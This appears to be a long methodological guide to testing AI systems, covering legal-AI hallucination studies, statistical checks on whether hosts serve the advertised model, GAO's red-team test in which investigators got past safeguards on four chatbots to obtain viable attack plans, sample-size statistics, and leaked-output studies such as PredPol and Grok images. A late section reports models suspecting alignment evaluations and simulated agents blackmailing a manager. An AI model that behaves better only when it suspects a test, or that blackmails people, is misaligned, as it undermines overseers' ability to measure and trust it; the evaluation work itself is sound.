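When researchers tested AI software for lawyers, one developer said they should have used a different product, and its objection led to a second test of that product. The software retrieves documents from a legal database and passes them to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters had advertised their tools as avoiding hallucinations, or invented information. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) checked this claim with 202 queries registered in advance. It counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it.

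Thomson Reuters sold AI-Assisted Research, a tool for general legal research, on its Westlaw platform, but refused the Stanford team's three requests for access. The team instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, a tool on the same platform that draws only on guides and articles that the company's own lawyers write and edit. The researchers acknowledged that this tool was more limited. The two products were easy to confuse, and Yale Law School had described Ask Practical Law AI as a Westlaw product. LawNext (2024), a legal technology news site, quoted Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, saying that the refusals illustrated how badly the field lacked transparency and benchmarks.

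Thomson Reuters objected when the results came out in May 2024. In a statement that infoDOCKET (2024) reproduced, the company said the team had used Ask Practical Law AI to research primary law (cases and statutes), "which is not its intended use". It also wanted researchers to agree on benchmarks and definitions with the industry. Emily Colbert, the executive in charge of the product, wrote on a Thomson Reuters blog that the product's designers meant it to decline questions unrelated to its own material.

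The company then gave the researchers the tool they had asked for. Colbert said this happened in the days before publication, after the team had offered the company an advance look. Magesh and colleagues wrote that they got access after first releasing their results. Colbert was confident that a follow-up study would be positive.

The revised paper reported these results:

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
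|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% |

Thomson Reuters was right that the first test had used the wrong product for the job. The intended tool, Westlaw's, gave accurate answers about twice as often as the substitute, Ask Practical Law AI. Much of the difference came from questions that Ask Practical Law AI had refused or answered without citing support, which fits Colbert's account of its design. But the substitution had also made the company look better on hallucination, the measure in the paper's title. LawNext (2024) reported after the second round that Westlaw's tool hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of its LexisNexis rival. When incomplete answers are excluded, both Thomson Reuters tools hallucinated a little under half the time, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI.

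The company's complaint would also be stronger if its own refusals hadn't led to the substitution. Still, a tester who has to use a substitute should name it in the headline finding. The first test could support the claim that "Ask Practical Law AI hallucinates", but the second test was needed to claim that "Thomson Reuters' legal research AI hallucinates".

The final comparison also has a smaller attribution problem, because the team tested Westlaw's tool between 23 and 27 May and the others between 22 March and 22 April. Lexis+ AI's answers changed even during the study, and LexisNexis released a second-generation version after the team finished testing. Magesh and colleagues couldn't tell whether the changes they saw came from the underlying model or from the company's own engineering. A month's gap is unlikely to explain why one tool hallucinated twice as often as the other, but the figures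 apply only to the products as they were in those weeks.

### Testing whether a host serves the model it advertises

A statistical test can sometimes detect a change to a model that the host hasn't disclosed, which careful logging can't do. The method that Gao and colleagues published in 2024 compares the host's answers with those from a copy of the model that the tester trusts. It needs many answers because models choose their words partly at random, so even an unaltered model may give different answers to the same question.

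1. The tester chooses a set of prompts. The main experiments used 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages, which the model had to continue.
2. The tester collects about ten answers per prompt from the trusted copy and another ten from the host, using the same settings.
3. A program compares pairs of answers to the same prompt. It scores each pair by how many positions hold the same token, a word or piece of a word. This measure is a **Hamming kernel**.
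4. The program averages the scores and calculates the **maximum mean discrepancy**, or MMD, which is a measure of the distance between the two sources.
5. The program shuffles all the answers into two arbitrary groups and recalculates the distance, many times over. If the real distance is larger than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the host's model differs from the trusted copy.

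The formula for the distance is:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

P is the trusted copy and Q is the host. The answers x and x′ come from P, while y and y′ come from Q. k is the similarity score for a pair of answers, and E is the average over many pairs. If the host serves the same model, answers from different sources are about as similar as answers from the same source, so the terms cancel to roughly zero.

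In a made-up example, two trusted answers match at 20% of positions on average, two host answers match at 26%, and a trusted answer and a host answer match at 20%. The distance is 0.20 + 0.26 − 2 × 0.20, or 0.06, because the host's answers are more alike than the trusted ones. Gao and colleagues saw signs of this at Perplexity, whose copy of Llama seemed to give less varied answers than Meta's original.

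The **power** of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that exists. With ten answers per prompt, the Hamming version had a median power of 77.4% against copies that the researchers had quantized or watermarked. An altered copy would therefore pass about one time in four, so a pass is weak evidence that nothing has changed. The test was much worse at detecting a mild form of quantization that stores each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. It detected fine-tuning, or further training on new data, more than half the time after the model had trained just once on 1,000 examples. Power also fell when the program compared characters instead of tokens, as a tester often must because many APIs return only text.

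Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each a particular Llama model at a particular host, in the summer of 2024. To give the hosts the benefit of the doubt, they failed an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. Eleven failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon Bedrock's. Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together, a conflict of interest that the researchers disclose. They also say they didn't share the results with any host before release.

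A copy that fails the test isn't necessarily worse. The researchers found only a moderate link between the distance between two endpoints and the difference in their scores on coding problems. But some of the distances were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, was. Someone who evaluates a model through a host that fails should name the host in the finding, without accusing it of cheating. These results are too old to show what the same companies serve now.

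Partial routing is especially hard to detect. By the formula, if a host sends a share q of calls to a different model, the distance shrinks to q² of what it would be if the host diverted every call. A host that diverts one call in ten therefore leaves only a hundredth of the distance to detect.

### Why the test needs a trusted reference

The test can show that two sources differ but not which of them is genuine. Published weights can provide the reference for an open model, but outsiders have no equivalent for a closed model such as Claude. The tester could compare a cloud host with the developer's own API, but a difference wouldn't show which of them had departed from the advertised model. Comparing an API's current answers with answers saved a month earlier can reveal that something has changed, but not whether the API was serving the right model to begin with.

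This kind of test would also be a poor way to settle whether Claude's API and website gave comparable voting information. The website's added instructions would probably change the wording, and the test might well flag the difference even if both gave the same correct date. Gao and colleagues' framework lets the tester replace the position-by-position score with one that records only whether each answer is correct. The test then checks for a difference in accuracy, which is what Anthropic and the nonprofit were arguing about.

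Later methods still depend on a trusted copy. *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based test that Zhu and colleagues proposed the same year. For each prompt, the tester takes one answer from the host and typically 100 from a copy running on the tester's own computers. A program then ranks the host's choice of words among the choices that were likely under the trusted model. If the host and the tester are running the same model, the ranks should spread out evenly, and bunching suggests an alteration. The tester needs the trusted copy's internal probabilities but only ordinary text from the host, so the host doesn't have to cooperate.

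Other checks use a shared random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. If the tester knows the seed, an honest host's answer should closely match the trusted copy's, so the tester can check individual answers instead of comparing whole distributions. But an uninvited tester can do this only if the host accepts or reveals the seed. Cryptographic proofs would offer even stronger assurance, but the host has to produce them. Gao and colleagues cite a system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction from a model far smaller than any commercial chatbot.

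### The minimum record

Good records would shorten most of these disputes. Magesh and colleagues set a useful example by naming the exact version of GPT-4 they used for comparison, gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09, and publishing the instruction they sent with each query. They also gave the dates of their tests, started a new conversation for every query to the legal tools and saved each complete response with its references. The table below extends that practice to cover the other failures.

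| What to record | What it lets others check |
|---|---|
| Full product name and, for an API, the complete model identifier | Whether the test used Meta AI or Llama 2, for example |
| Route for every answer: app, website, developer's API or named host | What share of the sample came from each configuration |
| Date and time of every answer | Whether an update fell in the middle of the study |
| Account type, location, language and any usage-limit notices | Whether the service might have switched to a smaller model |
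| System prompt, if the tester supplied one, and settings such as temperature, which controls randomness | Whether someone else can repeat the call |
| Tools available, and whether each answer used them | Whether a wrong date came from a failed search or from no search |
| Complete prompt and response, including citations, refusals and pop-ups | Whether a safeguard appeared, and what it did |
| Any model name or version that the service returned with the answer | Whether routing changed the model |

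Copied text usually omits pop-ups and usage notices, so a tester of a consumer product should also save screenshots. The tester will sometimes be unable to find out which model an app used or what its system prompt contained. It is better to record these details as "unknown" than to assume the app used the advertised model. The published claim should be only as specific as the record. A tester who used the free version of an app for two weeks in October can report what that app did in those weeks, but can't name the model if the app never identified it.

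During a long study, the tester should also rerun a small fixed set of questions through each route every few days. If the answers shift sharply between two dates, something in the system has probably changed, even if the developer hasn't announced it. The tester can then report the results from before and after the change separately instead of averaging them.

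## Designing a test that supports its claim

A tester can know exactly which system gave every answer and still publish a claim that the answers don't support, often because someone has confused two kinds of test. An **existence test** checks whether a system can be made to do something at all, such as help plan an attack. A **rate test** measures how often a system does something under stated conditions of use, such as how often it gives a wrong deadline to people who ask about registering to vote. One success is enough for an existence test, however many attempts came before it. A rate test requires a count of every attempt and some reason to think that the attempts resemble the use the claim describes.

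GAO ran existence tests long before chatbots. Its 2007 testimony, *Investigative Operations*, described how undercover staff had carried radioactive material across both the northern and southern US borders. GAO called such operations "irrefutable evidence" of how federal agencies perform under "live" conditions. The crossings proved that a smuggler could get through, but Congress couldn't learn from them how often border officers stopped smugglers.

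An unsuccessful existence test proves less than a successful one. If a team spends a week trying to make an agent leak a password and fails, a more skilled team may still succeed the next day. The first team can report how hard it tried, but it can't claim that the leak is impossible.

| Public claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "Someone can get this system to do X" | One documented success on a named system |
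| "It is easy to get this system to do X" | Several testers of ordinary skill, with the time and number of attempts each needed |
| "This system does X a third of the time" | Many separate questions that resemble real use, with every answer counted |
| "This system does X more often than that one" | The same questions, asked of both in the same period, and enough of them to rule out chance |
| "This system never does X" | No test can show this; a tester can only say that the rate is probably below some figure |

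Anthropic (2026) looked for harmful behaviour by AI agents in at least 14 models, eight of them from rival developers. It described its findings as the behaviours "we discover when, under controlled conditions, we actively look" for them. This careful wording makes clear that the results show the behaviours can occur, but don't measure how often agents misbehave in offices.

### The GAO test of four platforms

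GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains the most prominent existence test of 2026. Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire had asked GAO to examine how criminals and terrorists could misuse commercial AI. GAO did the testing in the spring, dated its report 16 October and released it on 18 November.

After talking to experts, GAO investigators chose two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They selected the four platforms with the highest usage as of April 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario, labeling them A and B for the bombing and C and D for the grid attack. GAO did not reveal which platform each letter stood for.

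Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a commentary on the report, describes the procedure in more detail. The investigators used individual subscriber accounts, starting with the free versions and later paying for Claude Pro, Google AI Pro and SuperGrok for higher usage limits. They were therefore testing consumer products, so GAO avoided an argument about APIs. They had also decided in advance that a test would end when the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

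All four platforms produced such information, each in less than 12 hours. Safeguards on all four denied requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past them every time, using what GAO calls common techniques. Brinsa adds that one company suspended the covert account after testing ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, and GAO couldn't tell whether those deletions were safeguards or errors.

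GAO then checked the quality of the information through research, surveillance and expert interviews. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the experts included a bomb squad commander at a big-city fire department. Brinsa also mentions a specialist from an association of electric companies. Investigators visited locations the platforms had suggested and found mistakes. One platform had put roads in the wrong place, according to Mascaro's Associated Press report, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). The investigators did not build a device or attack anything, and they left some steps unverified for reasons of safety and time.

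According to Brinsa, GAO called the information viable if someone could probably use it to plan an attack and carry it out. Information could meet this standard even if the attack would fail. The standard is still higher than in most tests of dangerous output, because evaluators often count any detailed answer as a success without asking an expert whether it is correct.

The evidence is weaker on how much difference AI made. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the platforms put it together in hours instead of weeks or months. None of the four tests had an investigator plan the same attack with only a search engine, so the time saved is an estimate. Regulators deciding how strict to be would need that comparison, because if a plan takes 12 hours with a chatbot and 15 without one, the problem is much smaller than GAO suggests.

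GAO's design also can't support a ranking of the platforms. Random assignment kept the investigators from giving a platform the scenario they expected it to handle worst. But ABC News reports that the investigators tested each platform only once, so nobody knows how Platform A would have handled the grid scenario, or whether it would have given the same help on a second attempt. With one success in one attempt, an exact 95% interval for the success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Treating the four tests as four attempts on the same system would raise the lower end to about 40%, but the tests were on four different products. Each attempt also took professional investigators hours of work, so the results are weak evidence of what a typical angry teenager would manage.

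### Whether the safeguards "failed"

News coverage treated the result as a failure of the safeguards. In *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, published by the trade publication Nextgov, Dille (2026) wrote that guardrails had "failed to prevent" investigators from developing detailed plans. In Brinsa's account, by contrast, the safeguards detected the danger and worked as designed, but the conversations continued and the investigators still got their plans.

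According to Brinsa, OpenAI replied that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and judged that three of them, less than 1%, fell short of its current policy. The investigators, however, made one attempt with ChatGPT, and it succeeded. Both counts can be right because OpenAI counted responses and the investigators counted attempts.

Attempts are the better unit for this kind of harm because an attacker needs only one usable plan, however many refusals came first. Counting by response still helps the company's engineers find the replies that went wrong. If OpenAI's count is right and only three responses broke its policy, much of the useful information may have been in responses that the policy allows, for example because each looked harmless by itself. Enforcing the existing rules more strictly wouldn't fix that, so OpenAI would have to judge whole conversations or refuse more ordinary questions.

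Mascaro reports that Anthropic didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system. The company said it took the finding seriously but couldn't verify GAO's results. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it "continues to work diligently" on safety with each release.

Google's point is correct but doesn't rebut the finding, which was about the products people were using in spring 2026. Still, nobody should quote the report as a test of the models on sale in November. ABC News reports that all four companies told GAO they had improved their models and safeguards since the study. A company that says its changes fixed the problem needs a new test to prove it.

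Anthropic's point is more serious, because a company can't correct or contest a result it can't examine. GAO had a good reason to redact its prompts and results, since publishing them would have given readers a method. It shared findings with the companies on request, according to ABC News. But a company would need the account details and the time of each exchange, or a full transcript, to find the conversation in its own logs. An evaluator who withholds these from the public should offer them privately to the company.

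The word "failed" is best avoided unless the writer says what the safeguards were supposed to achieve. The safeguards blocked some requests on every platform but did not stop an investigator from getting a viable plan, and a writer can report both facts in a sentence hardly longer than the headline version.

### Rate tests by Full Fact, NPR and NewsGuard

GAO could stop as soon as a platform gave it what it was looking for, but a tester measuring a rate has to fix the questions beforehand and count the good answers too. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from that project.

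For that report, Full Fact's staff marked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The staff judged whether the answers were factually correct, open about their sources and doubts, up to date, consistent over time and across wordings, and balanced on democratic questions. Full Fact published the questions and its own benchmark answers, so a company that disagrees with a mark can say exactly why.

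Chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current, or gave a rule for one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. In a few cases, a chatbot was clearly inconsistent.

An AI system's answer to the same question could be wrong one day and right the next. Most outside tests can't detect this change because they ask each question once. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong answer to a question on 30% of days. A tester who asks once has a 70% chance of recording the answer as correct. Asking once a day for ten days raises the chance of seeing at least one error to about 97%, if the days are independent. A developer who reruns a published question and gets the right answer therefore hasn't shown that the tester made a mistake.

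The choice of questions can matter even more than repetition. In an August analysis, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims that were then circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation, both before and after Full Fact published articles about the claims. In the benchmark, by contrast, no chatbot repeated the core falsehoods. Neither result is a general error rate for chatbots. The results probably differ because rules on voter ID have had years of accurate coverage, while a fake photograph from last week may have almost none.

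The before-and-after design helps identify why a chatbot gets a claim wrong. If it is wrong before anyone has debunked the claim, there may have been nothing reliable for it to find, but an error that persists afterwards more probably comes from how it searches or which sources it relies on.

NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, got a more favourable result. They built queries from false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia, then put them to popular chatbots and search engines (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than the search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

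Including search engines gave the test a baseline, which most tests of chatbots lack. Someone who doesn't ask a chatbot about a rumour will probably type it into a search engine, so the practical question is which does less harm. A 10% error rate looks bad in isolation but good if the alternative is wrong 20% of the time. GAO's study would have benefited from a similar comparison.

Publishing a good result, as NPR and NewsGuard did, should also make readers more willing to believe the bad results they publish. If testers publish only when a chatbot does badly, the published record will make chatbots look worse than they are, even if every test is sound. A year earlier, in August 2025, a NewsGuard audit had found false claims in 35% of answers from ten chatbots. The two tests used different questions, so the difference between their results doesn't show how much chatbots improved over the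 year.

### How many questions are enough

In the 2025 audit, each chatbot received 30 prompts. One of the ten, Grok, repeated false claims in 10 of its answers, or 33%. A different set of 30 prompts of the same kind would probably have produced a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The **Wilson interval** is a good choice for small samples and rates near zero:

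(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed error rate, n is the number of independent answers and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 10 errors in 30 answers, the interval runs from about 19% to 51%. Anyone reporting that result as "a third of answers" should add that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to a half.

| Errors | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
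|---|---|---|
| 3 in 30 | 10% | 3% to 26% |
| 10 in 30 | 33% | 19% to 51% |
| 17 in 30 | 57% | 39% to 73% |
| 100 in 300 | 33% | 28% to 39% |

The rows with 3 and 17 errors match the best and worst chatbots in NewsGuard's audit, Claude and Inflection. Their intervals don't overlap, so 30 prompts were probably enough to separate the top from the bottom, but they weren't enough to rank the six chatbots in the middle, which made 10 to 12 errors each. Using ten times as many questions makes the interval only about three times narrower, because its width shrinks roughly with the square root of n.

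Detecting a small difference between chatbots requires a large sample. In the voter study, Claude was wrong a third of the time and Copilot a quarter of the time. If those were their true error rates, a tester would need about 460 independent answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Asking both chatbots the same questions reduces that number somewhat, because some questions are hard for every chatbot and the comparison then removes that variation.

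### Why repeats are not new questions

A tester might try to get from 30 answers to 300 by asking each question ten times. This doesn't produce 300 independent observations, because a chatbot that gets a question wrong on the first try is likely to get it wrong again. With k questions asked m times each, the effective number of independent answers is:

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The symbol ρ stands for how strongly answers to the same question resemble each other, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always all right or all wrong. When ρ is 1, the 300 answers give as much information about the error rate as 30 independent answers, and the other 270 show only that the chatbot is consistent. When ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 55 independent answers, and an observed error rate of 33% has an interval of roughly 22% to 47%. The interval narrows to 28% to 39% only when ρ is 0.

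The same formula applies to different wordings of one question. NewsGuard's 30 prompts were ten false claims, each worded three ways, so the intervals in the table are probably somewhat too narrow. Full Fact's design is an extreme case, with 22 questions asked every day for ten weeks. That yields 1,540 answers from each chatbot, but if ρ were 0.5, an estimate of how the chatbot handles questions in general would be only about as precise as one from 43 independent answers.

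Full Fact's repeats do still show how stable a chatbot is on those 22 subjects, and 70 answers to the same question can establish that quite well. A tester with a fixed budget should spend it on new questions to estimate an overall error rate, and on repeats to find out whether users asking the same thing get different answers. Asking every question a few times is a reasonable compromise. The tester can then calculate an error rate for each question and treat those rates as the data.

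### What a clean result allows

Suppose a tester asks 100 independent questions and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so the tester can rule out rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. In general, a tester who finds no errors in n questions can rule out only rates above about 3/n at that confidence level.

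Whether 3% is reassuring depends on how many people ask. If a million people asked the chatbot similar questions before an election, 30,000 of them would get a wrong answer at a 3% error rate. To bring the upper limit down to one in a thousand, the tester would need to ask about 3,000 independent questions and find no errors in the answers, which is more than most outside groups can mark by hand.

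An attacker who keeps trying long enough will almost certainly get past a safeguard, even one that rarely fails. If a prompt gets past a filter once in 100 attempts, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success, assuming that each attempt is independent and nobody closes the account. Testers should therefore report how many times they tried to break a safeguard, even when they succeeded, because a break on the second attempt is a very different finding from a break on the two-thousandth.

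### Grading the answers

Confidence intervals don't account for mistakes in marking. Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of its answers wrong, and the grader catches every error but also marks 5% of the correct answers as wrong. The measured error rate will be 9.75%, nearly double the true one. Asking more questions won't help, because the extra answers will be mismarked at the same rate. Marking and the choice of questions are likely to matter far more than chance in a very large study, such as the one with 151,872 answers about voting.

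The tester should write the marking rules before seeing any answers. The rules must cover awkward cases, such as an answer that was right last month but is now out of date, one that gives the correct date after a wrong explanation, or a refusal. Some testers count refusals as failures and others leave them out, and this choice can reverse a ranking when one chatbot refuses far more than another. The simplest solution is to report refusals separately.

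Two people should then mark a sample of the same answers without knowing which company's chatbot wrote them. If they disagree about one answer in ten, a two-point difference between companies means very little. A tester who uses another model as the grader should compare its marks with human ones in the same way, and also check whether its marks favour any company's answers. Full Fact avoided that problem by marking answers by hand, which limited it to 22 questions.

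### Whether the prompts are contrived

Developers often object that nobody uses their products the way testers do. A tester can write questions full of false assumptions, keep rephrasing them until the chatbot makes a mistake, and publish the result as if ordinary people were likely to encounter the same mistake.

The objection has little force against an existence test of misuse, because attackers contrive their prompts too. GAO was more persistent than an ordinary customer, but the people it was imitating would be at least as persistent. The objection can defeat a rate test, however. NewsGuard's 2025 audit presented each false claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. All three are fair to test, but people don't use them equally often.

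A tester can correct for this by weighting each type of prompt by its share of real use. In an invented example, 90% of people who ask about a false claim ask neutrally, and the chatbot gets 4% of those questions wrong. Another 9% assume the claim is true, and it gets 20% wrong. The last 1% want help spreading the claim, and it complies 60% of the time. A simple average of the three error rates is 28%. The rate weighted by use is 0.9 × 4% + 0.09 × 20% + 0.01 × 60%, or 6%. A headline based on the simple average would give an error rate more than four times what users encounter. The 60% figure is still worth publishing as evidence that the chatbot often helps spread false claims when asked, which is a separate problem.

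Only the developer knows the real shares for its own product, but outsiders can estimate them. *WildChat* (Zhao et al., 2024) collected about a million conversations by giving people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish what they typed and the replies. A tester can draw a random sample of conversations on the relevant subject, sort them by type, and use the real wording, including typos. However, these users weren't typical customers, and their conversations are now old. For a new subject, such as this year's election rules, a tester may do better to recruit voters and have them write down what they would type, before they have seen any chatbot's answer.

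Real conversations are also hard to reuse after the first message, because a person's second message responds to what the old model said and may make no sense as a reply to the new one. A tester can avoid this by using only opening messages, but will then miss faults that appear late in long conversations. Having volunteers talk to the system live solves the problem, but it costs far more and no two conversations will be the same.

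A developer that still calls the sample unrealistic should be ready to publish better data. It could release the share of its users' questions in each of the tester's categories without exposing anyone's conversation. The tester could then redo the weighting in a few minutes.

### Models that suspect a test

Realistic prompts also matter because a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation tests whether a model would act against its developer's or users' wishes.

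A model that considers the possibility may not be sure of it, and may not have changed its behaviour. The earlier experiment on OpenAI's o3 is better evidence that suspicion can change what a model does. But at a rate of 96%, only about 20 out of 500 trials would contain no sign of suspicion. If the model behaved well in all 20, its true rate of bad behaviour in such cases could still be as high as 14%. Those 20 might also be unusual in other ways, such as being the shortest or simplest.

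Most outside testers can't do that calculation, because an ordinary customer usually sees the answer and at most a summary of the model's reasoning. If they find no deception, the result is worth publishing, but only as a finding about how the model behaves in that test.

A positive result is usually still valid if the model suspected a test. Dangerous instructions, for example, are just as useful to an attacker either way. Simulated actions are harder to interpret. A model that blackmails an invented manager in an invented company may have treated the scenario as fiction, and might act differently towards a real person. Anthropic's 2026 simulations of agents are open to that doubt, which is another reason for its cautious wording.

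Outsiders have the advantage of being able to test inside the ordinary consumer product with questions that real people have asked, whereas developers often test in an artificial setting that the model can recognise as a test. Outsiders can also check directly whether a model behaves better when it suspects a test. They can write the same task in several versions, from an obvious exercise with placeholder names to a copy of a real request with its attachments and irrelevant details. If bad behaviour becomes more common as the task looks more real, the more artificial versions were probably hiding some of it. If the rate stays flat, suspicion is a less likely explanation for good behaviour, although the model may have recognised every version as a test.

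## Working from leaked or published outputs

An evaluator can sometimes judge a system by studying outputs it has already produced for other people. The system may post its replies in public, or the company may leave its files on an open server. This evidence comes from real use, so the developer can't say the evaluator contrived the prompts, and the model is less likely to respond as if it were being tested. Real outputs can also reveal things that few people would think to test, such as whose photographs users choose to alter.

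An evaluator working from leaked or published outputs can't repeat a question or change one detail of it, and often doesn't have the prompt. The evaluator must check whether the material is authentic, then what determined which outputs it includes, and then whether it is right to hold and publish it. If the material might be illegal to possess, the evaluator must decide whether to hold it before downloading it.

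### Whether the material is authentic

Leaked or published outputs may be forged, or they may come from the system but never have reached a real user, as happens when a company runs its own tests. Test data is harder to spot than a forgery because its format looks right. The best check for both is to compare the material with facts from elsewhere, such as the dates of a customer's contract. Screenshots are weak evidence, much weaker than a live post on the developer's own account, because anyone can edit the text on a web page before taking one.

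The best-documented example concerns PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will happen so that police can patrol there. The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) describes how Dhruv Mehrotra, then a reporter at the technology site Gizmodo, built a search engine for police records, typed in "PredPol" and found some Los Angeles reports. They were in Amazon cloud storage, so he altered the URLs to look for more and found nearly eight million reports without password protection.

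Gizmodo analysed the reports with The Markup (2021), a nonprofit newsroom. The collection held 7.8 million predictions for 70 jurisdictions. Each prediction marked a 500-by-500-foot box with a date and time. Some were for customers the reporters hadn't expected, including one predicting protests in Bahrain. The reporters kept only American city and county forces with at least six months of data, and used contracts, press reports and the forces' own answers to confirm that each had used PredPol, and when. That left 38 forces. For 20 of them, the reporters deleted predictions that fell outside the dates of use. The final set held 5.9 million predictions.

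PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said that the data for at least 20 departments included "zombie reports", which the company had generated for internal testing after a department stopped using the software. If reporters had not checked the dates against the contracts, they would have counted predictions that no police officer ever received.

The company said the reports "appeared to be" from its software, which is about as much confirmation as an outsider can hope for. MacDonald also called the data "incomplete" but did not explain what was missing. His other specific complaint was that police in Jacksonville, Texas, had set up too many shifts and so received extra predictions. The Markup kept these because the police had received them. Keeping them is reasonable for comparing neighbourhoods within the town, provided the extra predictions were spread evenly, but it inflates one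 of the study's most striking figures, 19 predictions a day for an area of 1,810 people. The reporters offered to let MacDonald check their dates. He offered them free use of the software on public crime data if they dropped the leaked predictions, and stopped replying when they declined.

### What the PredPol predictions showed

The reporters matched each prediction to census data on the surrounding area. In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most-targeted areas had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In 28, the least-targeted areas had a higher proportion of White residents. In 27, low-income households were overrepresented in the most-targeted areas.

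The separate results are weaker than the figure of 32 suggests. Black residents were overrepresented in the most-targeted areas of 25 jurisdictions and Latino residents in 21, only a little over half. Correlations with predictions within jurisdictions were also weak, with medians of 0.16 for Black residents and −0.26 for White residents on a scale from −1 to 1. But the census areas were much larger than PredPol's boxes, which may have hidden part of the pattern. The reporters looked at single blocks in 135 areas whose population had changed little. In about two-thirds of these areas, the most-targeted block had a higher Black or Latino share than the median block.

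MacDonald replied that the software had no demographic information and that people in the targeted areas reported more crime, which would explain the disparity but doesn't deny it. The predictions alone can't show whether he was right about crime or how police used them. In Plainfield, New Jersey, records showed that officers responded to less than 2% of the predictions, and The Markup found no strong link between predictions and arrests in the places that supplied data. The study therefore supports the claim that PredPol recommended more patrols in poorer and less White neighbourhoods, but it doesn't show that the software caused more arrests there.

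### What determines which outputs an evaluator sees

PredPol's server held routine reports, so nobody had selected them for being embarrassing, but chatbot conversations usually reach outsiders because someone chose to share them. In November 2025 *The Washington Post* published an analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had made public through share links and that the Internet Archive had preserved. ChatGPT began its replies with some form of "yes" almost ten times as often as with "no", and about 10% of the conversations appeared to involve the user's emotions.

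Researchers at OpenAI and several universities had published a different kind of study that September, using a sample of messages from ordinary accounts. They classed only 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection. The two studies used different categories, and one counted messages where the other counted conversations, so the gap may have several causes. But sharing alone could produce one just as large. If a proportion p of all conversations has some feature, and users share those conversations s times as often as others, the proportion in the public collection is:

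ps / (ps + 1 − p)

With p at 1.9% and s at 6, the result is about 10%. The bias could also go in the opposite direction, since many people would be less willing to share a conversation about their marriage than one about a spreadsheet. Without knowing s, an evaluator can use shared conversations to show that something happens, but not to estimate how often.

Selection bias often becomes visible when someone collects the same kind of output in another way and gets a different result. The evaluator should be particularly suspicious of material from an insider, because an employee worried about dangerous replies will naturally copy those. The evaluator should ask for all the outputs from a fixed period and, if the source can't supply them, say in the published account that the source chose the examples.

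### Counting Grok's images on X

Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X that posts its replies publicly. *The New York Times* reported that users sent it huge numbers of requests to undress people in photographs (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*). Between 31 December and 8 January the account posted more than 4.4 million images, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. Interest had risen sharply after Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini.

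Bouchaud (2026) published an early count of images in *Grok Unleashed*, for the European nonprofit AI Forensics. The *Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published their own counts on 22 January. All three used AI models to sort the images.

| Count | Images examined | Period | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
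| CCDH | 20,000, chosen at random | 29 December to 8 January | Photorealistic people in sexual positions, underwear or swimwear, or images of sexual fluids | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |

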